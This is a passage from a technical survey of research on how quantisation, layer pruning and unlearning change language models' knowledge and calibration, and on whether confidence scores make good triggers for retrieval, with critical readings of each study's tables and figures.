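Arts went from the best subject to the worst by M-ratio, while the order of the four subjects by AUROC stayed the same. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 for M-ratio, though his published ratios give −0.20, and 1.00 for AUROC. With only four subjects, neither figure is strong evidence. Two unrelated orderings would match exactly once in 24 times, and history and geography were only 0.004 apart in the 16-bit model.

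Cacioli attributes the changes in the ratio meta-d′/d′ to its denominator, because quantisation changed d′ by different amounts in different subjects. For arts, that explains only half of the fall in the ratio. The rise in d′ from 0.56 to 0.89 would by itself have cut the ratio by 37%, but meta-d′ also fell by 37%.

Noise may explain much of the rest. Cacioli warns that the ratio is unstable when d′ is below 0.5, as it was for science in both versions and for geography in the quantised one. At the same reduced precision, science had the lowest ratio of the four subjects (0.79) on his earlier sample of questions and the highest (1.35) on the new one. Changing the questions therefore shifted the ratio about as much as quantising the model did.

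Quantisation changed AUROC by only −0.04 to +0.03, so this model's confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well, but it was about as good at this as before. The compression was mild, and the study covers one model. Cacioli cites Proskurina and colleagues (2024), who found that heavier, 4-bit quantisation lowered confidence in the correct answers, most of all where the original model was already unsure.

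He found the discrepancy when a training experiment failed. He had identified science as the quantised model's weak subject, so he trained the model on 651 science examples to be more confident when it was right, then tested it at 16 bits. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong science answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.54, which was well within the margin of error. The average gap can widen while the two groups of answers overlap as much as before, if confidence also becomes more spread out within each group. A wider average gap therefore does not prove that the model has become better at spotting its errors.

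### Removing attention layers

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) pruned whole attention layers, which carry information between tokens, from five models. They ran a small sample of text through each model and compared every attention layer's output with its input. They removed the layers that changed their input least, one at a time, up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36. After each removal, they measured accuracy and expected calibration error on eight datasets.

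The models still performed well with many layers removed. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Mistral 7B scored 80.9% with all its layers, 79.8% with eight removed, 76.1% with 12 removed, and 59.2% with 16 removed.

Calibration was less predictable. The table shows how many combinations of model and dataset had calibration that got worse, and how many had calibration that fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not.

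| Type of task | Calibration got worse | Calibration moved out of step with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Judging a statement or question against a text | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Of these tasks, the multiple-choice questions come closest to testing memory, and calibration on them got worse almost every time. On the other tasks, calibration rose and fell erratically. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that short labels are part of the reason. When the answer is a single word such as "positive", the model's confidence depends on one or two tokens, and a small disturbance can change it a lot. Accuracy on these tasks could be erratic too. Removing one layer raised Llama 2's score on film reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%, though it is unlikely that this increased the model's knowledge of films.

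In the two Qwen models, pruning often improved calibration on sentiment tasks, probably because confidence fell along with accuracy. Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence, which makes a model miss searches it needs, from underconfidence, which makes it search unnecessarily. A tester who wants to predict search behaviour should therefore report average confidence next to average accuracy.

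Most of these datasets do not test stored facts. BoolQ, for example, supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question, and removing 16 layers from Mistral cut its accuracy on BoolQ from 83.6% to 50.1%. The pruned model failed to use text already in its prompt, so searching would not have helped. Lighter pruning may spare the ability to use that text. Tropeano and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jin and colleagues, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, which reports in its subtitle that "fact recall deteriorates before in-context learning".

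### Choosing what a model forgets

Compression damages whatever it happens to damage. In unlearning, the developer chooses. The forget set contains the examples the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples it should still handle as before. A common training objective combines the two:

Loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the questions in the forget set or learns to refuse them. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at anything else. λ sets the balance between the two losses.

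*TOFU* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) supplies both sets, using 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model can learn about these authors only by training on the answers. A researcher can therefore train another copy without the forget set and see how a model that never learned those facts behaves. Zhao and colleagues used the same benchmark when they deleted entries from their model's database.

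A developer seldom knows which facts a model holds about a real person. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced this problem with 20 of the TOFU authors. They taught the model ten facts about each author, then asked for only five to be deleted. In a second run, the request also included five facts the model had never learned. They used gradient ascent without a retain loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the model's error on the forget set. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the correct answers.

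| Facts | Before unlearning | Request covers learned facts only | Request also covers facts never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Asking the model to forget some facts about a person weakened its memory of other facts about that person barely more than its memory of facts about unrelated authors, so forgetting did not spread to everything it knew about the person. Asking it to forget facts it had never learned had little effect on the target facts but caused a lot of damage elsewhere.

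An author whom the model has only partly forgotten is very useful for testing search decisions, because the tester can compare a lost fact with a surviving fact about the same person. Differences in fame or subject then cannot explain why the model searches for one fact and not the other. The tester still has to rerun the closed-book questions to identify the lost facts, because the model also lost facts outside the forget set.

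### What unlearned models write

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined what a model writes when asked about facts it has lost. They compared nine unlearning methods, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. The forget set covered hazardous biology, and the questions came from the WMDP benchmark. Before unlearning, the model answered 64.7% of the benchmark's four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

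The methods belong to three families:

- Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions on the subject with a refusal.
- Randomising methods such as RMU push the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random pattern.
- Gradient-ascent methods lower the probability of the original text.

For Gu and colleagues, an honest unlearned model keeps its other abilities, admits that it lacks the deleted knowledge, and sticks to that admission. They measured the refusal rate on 1,200 open questions. They then asked the model whether it was really sure it did not know, and counted how many refusals survived:

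Refusal rate after two rounds = refusal rate × share of refusals that survive the follow-up

| Model | Refused at first | Still refused after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR, another randomising method | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU removed most of the knowledge, but the model almost never refused to answer. Its measured refusal rate of 1.4% is below the refusal detector's 2.3% false-positive rate, so the true rate may be zero. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the RMU model invented a description of the drug. A gradient-ascent model produced repetitive nonsense, which is easier to notice.

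Refusal training raised the refusal rate, but when it followed RMU, the model abandoned nearly three in five of the resulting refusals after one mild follow-up. Gu and colleagues conclude that this training links particular wordings to the phrase "I don't know", and that the link often fails when a user rephrases the question. Refusal training on its own also left the knowledge in place. In a second model, with 8 billion parameters, it raised the refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%.

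The training data may have made this worse. Some of the refusals in it were statements that the model could not provide information about biological weapons. These refusals express unwillingness, which a model can learn without learning anything about the limits of its knowledge.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a model appear to admit ignorance when it isn't doing so. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and the 8-billion-parameter model chose it 71.0% of the time after one gradient-ascent method. When they replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the model chose that 71.1% of the time, so it was avoiding the first four options. When they shuffled the order of the options for Zephyr, its rates for the two fifth options fell to 19.2% and 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from random choice.

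### A remedy that acts inside the model

ReVa, the remedy that Gu and colleagues propose, trains the model's internal activity instead of its words. It has three steps:

1. RMU or a similar method removes the knowledge.
2. The researchers ask the resulting model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, with an instruction to admit ignorance. They record the activity just before each reply and average it. The average, r, represents the state in which the model refuses.
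3. They train the model so that its activity on the forget set moves towards r.

The loss for the third step is:

Loss = average over tokens of ‖activity − c × r‖²

Here c is a constant that sets the strength. RMU uses the same formula with a random direction in place of r. A separate loss on general text is meant to protect the model's other knowledge, and it seems to have worked. After ReVa, the model answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before. When the researchers skipped the first step, the model kept its knowledge and refused only about 2% of the questions.

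ReVa's refusals held up better in the follow-up test than those from refusal training, but the test may overstate ReVa's performance. A model passes by answering "yes" when asked whether it is sure it does not know, so a general tendency to say "yes" would raise the score. One of the honesty measures for retained knowledge has the same weakness, since a model succeeds by answering "yes" when asked whether its own answer was reasonable. In a longer and more convincing test with reworded questions, ReVa's refusal rate started at 64.0%, fell to 51.5% in the second round and reached 25.5% in the fifth. In multiple-choice questions the model still chose "I don't know" less than 10% of the time.

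ReVa also needs the forget set. It trains the model to enter a refusing state when a text is about hazardous biology, which doesn't require the model to detect that a fact is missing. A developer who has compressed a model has no list of what it lost, so ReVa would not work on a compressed model unless the model also refused when asked about lost facts outside the training set.

### The dispute over good forgetting

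Researchers disagree about what a model should do after losing a fact. Gu and colleagues want it to say it doesn't know, and count an invented answer as dishonest. TOFU instead compares the model with one that never learned the facts, a standard the model can meet while still inventing answers.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, try to connect the two ideas through uncertainty. They define unlearning as returning the model to the entropy it would have had if its training data had not included the fact. Obfuscation hides the fact by adding false ones. They argue that obfuscation leaves too little uncertainty, because it moves probability from the true answer to a few distractors, and that a well-chosen question can still get the model to give the true answer.

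In tests by Sun and colleagues, an obfuscated model said that Benedetto Varchi, an Italian, was born in New York City. This counts as successful forgetting when answers are scored by their overlap with the correct one, so the researchers added yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to test whether the model still retained the true fact.

Their own method uses 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person the model should forget, and trains it to give every option the same probability. A retain loss keeps its answers about other people unchanged. The model then refused 92.7% of open questions about the forgotten people, although the training never included a refusal. However, they adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, so the refusals did not result only from training it to be uncertain.

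Equal probabilities also don't quite meet their definition. A model that has never read about a German historian could still guess from his name that he was more likely born in Germany than in Peru. If it gave four towns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy would be 1.28, compared with 1.39 for equal probabilities. Training for equal probabilities would remove some of this general knowledge along with the fact.

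The inference from uncertainty to refusal is even weaker, because a model can be highly uncertain and still name a town. On SimpleQA, o4-mini hardly ever abstained, so Sun and colleagues' assumption that a modern model will refuse when it lacks an answer does not hold as a general rule.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets separate requirements for knowledge and behaviour. When the model must choose from given options, the correct one should rank neither first nor reliably last, because a model that always avoids the right answer still reveals it. When the model may answer freely, it should decline questions about the deleted facts and answer the rest. Its other abilities should stay the same.

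The researchers trained models that read both text and images, using invented people with photographs. One loss lowers the probability of the specific words to forget, such as a name. Another trains the model to respond like a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the original model that is told the information is unavailable. The researchers blocked the forgotten words in the teacher's output, because the teacher tends to complete a name once the model being trained has started writing it.

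In a 4-billion-parameter model, this cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people from 49.2% to 1.7%, while accuracy on retained people rose from 42.2% to 44.0%. Guessing would score far higher than 1.7%. A model could score this low by declining to choose or by having learned to avoid the right answer, and the first requirement rules out the second kind of model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 5% on the forget set but only from 60.8% to 40% on a separate test set.

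The right standard depends on whether the fact was removed deliberately or lost by accident. If a person has asked a company to delete private details, a refusal that only hides them is a failure, because someone may extract them with another question. If the loss was accidental, hidden knowledge is a smaller problem, because the refusal is only a needless abstention. However, the tester will wrongly record the fact as lost unless the closed-book test also uses multiple-choice questions or tells the model to guess.

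### Removing memorised text without a list

The weight edit described by Merullo and colleagues needs no forget set, which makes it more like compression. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, published by their interpretability company, Goodfire, explains why the edit finds memorised text. If a model has learned one passage by heart, a small change to the relevant weights badly damages its prediction of that passage. The same change has little average effect across many texts, because few of them use those weights. The edit estimates this average sensitivity from a random sample of training text and sets the least sensitive components to zero.

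After the edit, the model's accuracy at reciting memorised text fell to between 3% and 16% of its original level. It also lost historical quotations that the researchers had not used to make the edit, which shows that the effect was not specific to their sample. Factual recall and arithmetic declined less, and logical reasoning improved slightly in some tests. In one example, the edited model set out the steps of a word problem correctly but made a mistake in the final calculation.

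Such an error would be easy to miss because everything before it is sound. Goodfire also found that the edited model wrote more coherent text than a model treated with a rival unlearning method. That coherence removes one of the few warnings a reader might get. The explainer does not report whether the model's confidence fell on the facts it lost.

In an experiment with image classifiers, forgetting improved the model's answers. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the model repeated 3.5% of these false labels, down from 81.6%, and labelled 66.5% of these images correctly, up from 10.5%. Once the memorised label was gone, the model could use what it had learned about cats or cars in general, but general knowledge cannot replace a lost birth date.

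### Confident errors and the missing search tool

The damaged models in these experiments had no search tool. Cohen and colleagues gave their model one in 2026, but that model had never learned most names. Researchers who delete hazardous or private facts have an obvious reason to leave search out, because it could return what they removed. That reason doesn't apply to the compression studies, and a compressed model on a phone is one of the most likely to need search.

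Although the experiments did not include a search tool, they can still suggest where a retrieval trigger would go wrong. A system that searches whenever the model declines to answer would almost never search after RMU, because RMU left the model inventing answers to nearly every question. After refusal training, the system would search more often, but many of those searches would be for facts the model still retains.

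Gradient ascent would cause a different problem for a trigger based on token probabilities. The loss on a forgotten answer is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training can keep moving probability from the answer to unrelated tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the entropy of the first token dropped sharply after this treatment, so the model was more confident by this measure even though it had lost the knowledge. An entropy trigger would therefore be less likely to start a search.

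## Replay experiments with confidence as the retrieval trigger

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, measured how changing only the confidence score that triggers retrieval affects what undamaged models look up.

### How the replay works

In a live test, two triggers that search at different moments also lead the model to different queries, passages and answers. A tester can't tell how much of the final difference comes from the triggers. Matched trajectory replay avoids this problem by collecting every answer first and applying the triggers afterwards:

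1. For each question, Chhikara fixed a sequence of passages, alternating those that contain needed facts with distractors that resemble the question but don't help to answer it. The passages went in rotation into three slices, and each lookup reveals the next slice.
2. The model answered each question after zero, one, two and three lookups (depths 0 to 3). Each time it gave a short answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and a second language model judged whether the answer was correct.
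3. Using 4,910 other questions, all at depth 0, Chhikara fitted a calibration map for each model. The map replaces stated confidence with observed accuracy. If answers given at 90% were right half the time, it turns 0.9 into 0.5.
4. A simple program then went through the stored records twice, once with raw confidence and once with calibrated confidence. It gave the stored answer if confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise made another lookup. If confidence was still below 0.7 after three lookups, it abstained at 0.3 or below and marked the question for escalation above that.

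The program read each record only when it reached that depth. Both runs used the same answers, passages and thresholds, so any difference between the two runs comes from the confidence scores.

The calibration map never reverses the order of two scores, although it can create ties, so calibrating has nearly the same effect as raising the threshold on raw confidence. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) confirmed this in a separate experiment in *Know Before You Fetch*. When they chose the best threshold for raw and calibrated scores separately, calibration changed no retrieval decisions in any of 50 comparisons. The replay therefore shows the effect of shifting the scores while keeping the threshold at 0.7, but calibration gives the trigger no new information about which answers are wrong.

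### What calibration changed

Chhikara tested three open-weight models on 1,852 questions from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue. Both sets require the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and MuSiQue is harder. Each cell below gives the result with raw confidence, then with calibrated confidence.

| Model and question set | Committed accuracy | Coverage | Overall accuracy | Lookups per question |
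|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1% → 83.1% | 100% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 46.3% | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.9% → 89.0% | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.7% → 78.7% | 0.44 → 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9% → 79.9% | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9% → 45.5% | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 3.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 49.9% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 36.0% | 45.6% → 28.9% | 1.16 → 2.59 |
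| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 43.7% → 59.5% | 95.4% → 65.3% | 41.7% → 38.8% | 1.10 → 2.14 |

Committed accuracy rose in every case, by 15.8 to 41.0 points. Overall accuracy, which counts an abstention the same as an error, rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA and fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue.

Mistral's results on MuSiQue are the most extreme. With raw confidence, the program answered 603 of the 605 questions, getting 96 right and 507 wrong. With calibrated confidence, it answered only 44, getting 20 right and 24 wrong, so it avoided 483 errors but lost 76 correct answers. It also made nearly three lookups per question. By the third lookup, Mistral's stored answers were right on 54.9% of the questions, or about 332, but the program discarded most of these correct answers.

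Whether this is an improvement depends on the scoring. If an error loses 1 point and a lookup loses 0.1, as in the earlier example, calibration raises Mistral's average score on MuSiQue from −0.71 to −0.30, even though its overall accuracy falls. Calibration also raises the score in the other five cases. But on MuSiQue, all three models would have scored higher by abstaining immediately, which scores 0.

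Making all three lookups every time before answering gave the best overall accuracy in all six cases, with 83.0% to 89.3% on HotpotQA and 54.9% to 61.7% on MuSiQue. This is partly because the fixed sequences always supply every needed passage by the third lookup, and overall accuracy doesn't penalize lookups. With the payoffs above, this policy still scores well ahead of the calibrated trigger for Mistral. For the other two models, the two policies score within about 0.06 points of each other.

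### Why the map failed after three lookups

Chhikara also measured expected calibration error at each depth. The figures are in percentage points, again for raw and then calibrated confidence.

| Lookups made | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| One | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| Two | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
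| Three | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

Without any passages, the models were far too confident, so the map learned to lower their scores. With all the passages, their high confidence was much closer to their actual accuracy, but the map still lowered it. After three lookups, Mistral stated at least 90% confidence on 2,293 of the 2,457 questions. Its average confidence on these was 93%, and 78.9% of the answers were right. The map reduced the average to 55.7%, below the 70% threshold, which is why the program rejected so many correct answers.

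The map also combined two very different question sets, with about three HotpotQA questions for each MuSiQue question. Answers whose calibrated score passes the 0.7 threshold should be right at least 70% of the time, but on MuSiQue they were right only 45.5% of the time for Mistral and 59.5% for Qwen.

Confirming one intermediate fact can also make a model's confident wrong answers more common until the model receives the rest of the evidence, according to a finding by Lathkar cited in *Not One Belief* (2026).

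A map fitted at every depth would help, but calibration alone does not guarantee that confidence changes when the evidence does. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, prove this by splitting the average squared error of a confidence score into two parts:

Error = error in each question's average confidence + error in how confidence changes with the evidence

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time without passages and 80% of the time with them. A constant confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated over the two cases together, so the first part is zero. The second part is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between confidence and accuracy in each case. A trigger using this score would make the same decision before and after the search.

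Li and colleagues addressed this by training a model on the same question with different amounts of evidence, from no passages to all the needed ones. They measured how often the model answered correctly in each case, then trained its confidence to match that rate. On MuSiQue, this lowered the Brier score of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.182 to 0.092. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence to fit the same cases lowered it to 0.123. Rescaling therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement without retraining, provided the data included questions with evidence.

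### Whether the answer is right and whether another lookup would help

A calibrated confidence score estimates the probability that the current answer is right, but it doesn't measure how much another lookup would help. The survey *From Search to Decision* (2026) likewise distinguishes recognising uncertainty from estimating whether retrieval is worthwhile.

Chhikara compared each stored answer with the one given after the next lookup. Averaged over the three models, 17.7% of lookups turned a wrong answer into a right one and 3.6% did the reverse, a net gain of 14.1 percentage points. Lookups were therefore usually worthwhile in this set-up if they used few resources. The published counts combine all confidence levels, so it is unclear whether the helpful lookups were the ones made at low confidence.

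The counts limit how much a better trigger could improve accuracy. Dong and colleagues prove that making the best choice for each question about whether to search beats the better fixed policy by exactly the smaller of the two rates. That is 3.6 points for an average lookup here, so a perfect trigger would mainly reduce the number of lookups.

The average also hides large differences between successive lookups. A HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, and the fixed sequence puts the second one in the third slice. Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA was 66.6% after one lookup, 66.4% after two and 83.0% after three. A trigger based only on the value of the next lookup would have stopped after the first. To reach the third, it would have to estimate the value of later lookups too, as *Stop-RAG* (2025) does with a learned value function.

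### Measuring the value of a lookup directly

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, measured the value of continuing to search by running a model repeatedly from the same saved point. In some runs it had to answer from what it already had, and in the others it could search up to three more times. The value is the difference in success rate between the two sets of runs. For one question, about the birthplace of Leonard Nathan, the model was right in one of four runs without further search and in all four with it.

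On 1,632 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, searching raised the success rate by 5.7 points on average, but the gain varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. Ning and colleagues asked a model to forecast its chances with and without search, and corrected those forecasts using results from earlier questions. The corrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1797, compared with 0.2145 for predicting the average success rate every time. Nearly all of the improvement (99.9%) came from predicting how likely the model was to succeed at all. The corrected forecasts explained almost none of the variation in the gain from searching, and no method fitted to the earlier questions explained as much as 2% of it.

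Training simple predictors on up to 1,100 questions from the same model and search engine did not help much either. These results are strong evidence that predicting success and predicting the value of a search are different tasks. Predicting the value of a search may still be possible, since these predictors used only stated probabilities and fairly simple features of the text.

Other studies find that confidence does partly predict whether a first lookup will help. Dong and colleagues looked at questions where retrieval changed whether the answer was correct. Low confidence before searching predicted improvement rather than harm with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74 when the model went from no passages to one. When it went from one passage to five, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.58, close to chance. The first result makes sense because a confident answer is usually already right, so a passage can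 rarely improve it but can still make it wrong. But confidence measured before the search contains no information about what the first passage left out.

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, found a similar result for three commercial models. Low stated confidence predicted a benefit from searching with an AUROC of 0.628, but its correlation with the size of the benefit was only 0.154, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in benefit. This weak correlation makes the result more consistent with those of Ning and colleagues than it appears from the AUROC alone.

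Searching only at low confidence gave the commercial models an average score of 0.483 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.467 for always searching and 0.459 for searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions. Not all of this lead comes from better choices about when to search. On one question set, OpenAI's model searched on all 500 questions under the low-confidence rule and still scored 0.015 higher than when set to always search, so ordinary differences between runs can produce a gap about as large as the average lead over always searching. Asking for a first answer also raised token use by 28.2% over always searching.

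*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that better calibration helps identify the questions that benefit from retrieval. It reports that a model fine-tuned for better-calibrated confidence gained 0.43 points of accuracy for each 1% of questions searched, compared with 0.36 for the original model. However, fine-tuning, unlike the map in the replay, can change a model's answers and the order of its confidence scores. The fine-tuned model also searched on 20% of questions, compared with 25% for the original, and a lower search rate tends to raise this measure because it leaves out the less doubtful questions.

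A system can predict the benefit of retrieval much better if it sees the search results first. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared predictors for two models on three question sets. Predictors that used only the question and general statistics about the documents correlated with the actual gain at 0.14 at most. A trained predictor that read the retrieved passages reached up to 0.50, and one that also read the answers written with and without them reached 0.45 to 0.89. By then the system has already run the search and written both answers, so such a predictor can help it choose which answer to give but can't help it avoid an unnecessary search.

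*When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant result for models with little memory. Its 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only 2.2% of MuSiQue questions correctly from memory and 11.9% with retrieved text. When the system could use retrieval on half the questions, triggers based on token probabilities reached 8.1% and 8.4%, while choosing questions at random would be expected to reach about 7%. A trigger that used only features of the question, such as its complexity, reached 9.8%. When nearly every answer from memory is wrong, the trigger needs to predict which searches will succeed, because detecting wrong answers helps little.

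### Limits of the replay

In the replay, a model never writes a search query, and it always receives the needed passages by the third lookup. A damaged model that writes poor queries would therefore look better in a replay than in actual use. Chhikara acknowledges that the fixed sequences may overstate how reliable retrieval is.

The judge is another weakness, because no one checked its decisions against human ones. If it misjudged 2% of answers at random, those errors could account for up to about 1.5 points of the reported 3.6% harm. Labels based on word overlap can also be wrong. Qian and colleagues read 60 cases that their scoring had marked as harmful and found that 52 were.

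The replay also gives abstentions and escalations no penalty and no credit. A model that abstains immediately has the same overall accuracy on a question as one that abstains after three lookups. Users would usually care about the wasted time, and escalation would take someone else's time too.

Finally, none of the three models lost any memory during the experiment. They knew different amounts to begin with, but they also differed in size and training, so comparing them can't show what would happen to one model as it loses facts.

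### Replaying a model at several levels of memory loss

A tester could run the replay on an original model and three compressed copies. Every version would see the same passages in the same order and answer at all four depths. The tester would then compare three ways of calibrating confidence:

- a map fitted to the original model and kept for every copy;
- a new map for each copy, fitted without passages;
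- a new map for each copy at each depth.

Suppose the original model is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence without passages. The original model's map converts 0.95 to 0.8, so the program answers from memory. After compression, the model still states 95% confidence but is right only 30% of the time. If the program still uses the original map, it keeps answering from memory and never looks up the lost facts.

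The second map turns 0.95 into 0.3, so the program searches. With the retrieved passages, the model again states 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time, but the map still gives 0.3, so the program keeps searching until it runs out of lookups and then abstains. Mistral came close to this on MuSiQue even with its memory intact. Memory loss would make the problem worse, because it lowers accuracy before retrieval and may leave accuracy after retrieval almost unchanged.

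The third map gives 0.3 before the search and 0.85 after it, so the program looks up the fact and then answers. If the program performs poorly even with this map, that would suggest that the confidence scores have lost information, as it would with a refitted threshold.

The tester should report each result separately for lost, surviving and never-known answers. The tester can also use the stored records to measure how much the remaining lookups would have improved each answer, and so check whether the program searched where searching helped, rather than only where the model was unsure. Each version should answer several times at each depth, as in the closed-book test. Using more than one order of passages would keep results from depending on where the second supporting passage falls.

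HotpotQA would suit this test better than MuSiQue. Without passages, Mistral answered about 724 of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only about 64 of the MuSiQue ones, so degrading its memory could remove few correct answers on MuSiQue. With 10 answers at each depth, four versions of a model would need about 393,000 answers to cover all 2,457 questions. The tester could then try any number of thresholds without running the models again. A smaller live test, in which each version writes its own queries, would show how much of the benefit remains when retrieval may miss the right passages.

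## Observed behaviour of models with search tools

In a replay, the tester chooses the passages, but in ordinary use a model decides whether to search, writes its own queries and decides when to stop. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that could make these decisions themselves, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

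### OverSearchQA

OverSearchQA, a benchmark built at Apple and Duke University, has 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Some of these are about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Without matching, a model could have declined the unanswerable questions because they were longer or about stranger subjects, and differences in search behaviour could also have come from the subject matter. Matching rules out most of these explanations, but the two halves of the question set still come largely from different source datasets and may differ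 in style.

Each model answered once without search and once with up to 10 searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of answerable questions each model got right and the share of unanswerable ones it declined, first without search and then with it.

| Model and release year | Right answers | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 57.5% → 71.7% | 53.5% → 47.6% |
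| o4-mini (2025) | 62.5% → 73.2% | 52.3% → 49.2% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 62.2% → 72.5% | 50.0% → 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (2025) | 60.7% → 72.1% | 52.8% → 52.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (2025) | 62.2% → 72.8% | 53.3% → 51.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 59.8% → 71.3% | 52.0% → 48.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B (2025) | 56.1% → 67.5% | 54.1% → 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 43.3% → 64.2% | 53.5% → 49.1% |
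| Hermes 3 3B (2024) | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% |
| Published average | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

Xie and colleagues report that, in relative terms, search raised answer accuracy by 24.0% and lowered correct abstention by 12.8%. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 13.3 and correct abstention fell by 7.0.

The fall in abstention also comes mostly from one model, Hermes. The nine figures without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, so the average fall is closer to 6 points, and without Hermes it is 2.5 points. Seven of the other eight models declined fewer unanswerable questions with search, so the effect is probably real, but it is small compared with the grading error. When a person checked 100 responses, the grading model disagreed with 16 of the person's decisions.

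The two models with 3 billion parameters gained the most accuracy from search, about 20 points each, compared with 10 to 14 for the larger models. With search, Llama 3.2 3B scored higher than any of the larger models did without it. Hermes, the other 3B model, gained nearly as much, but the two behaved very differently when there was nothing to find. With search, Hermes stopped declining most of the questions it should have declined.

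A model might stop declining to answer partly because documents seldom mention what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Six models declined 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved passages did so, but only 16% to 20% of the time when none did. These groups contain different questions, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference. To test this directly, the researchers added 10 such passages per question to the collection. Correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine often failed to return them. Telling the models that they could abstain worked better, raising correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, though answer accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

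### More reasoning and more searches

OpenAI's o4-mini has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Between the low and high settings, its answer accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. The main table lists correct abstention at 49.2% for the same model at its default setting, so ordinary variation between runs could easily produce a difference of that size. The high setting nearly tripled the computing cost per correct response compared with the low setting.

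Raising the limit on searches from 0 to 19 had a clearer effect, increasing o4-mini's answer accuracy from 62.5% to about 74% but reducing correct abstention from 52.3% to 46.3%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first few searches, as the average of the two rates was 57.4% without search, 60.9% with up to three searches and 60.1% with up to 19.

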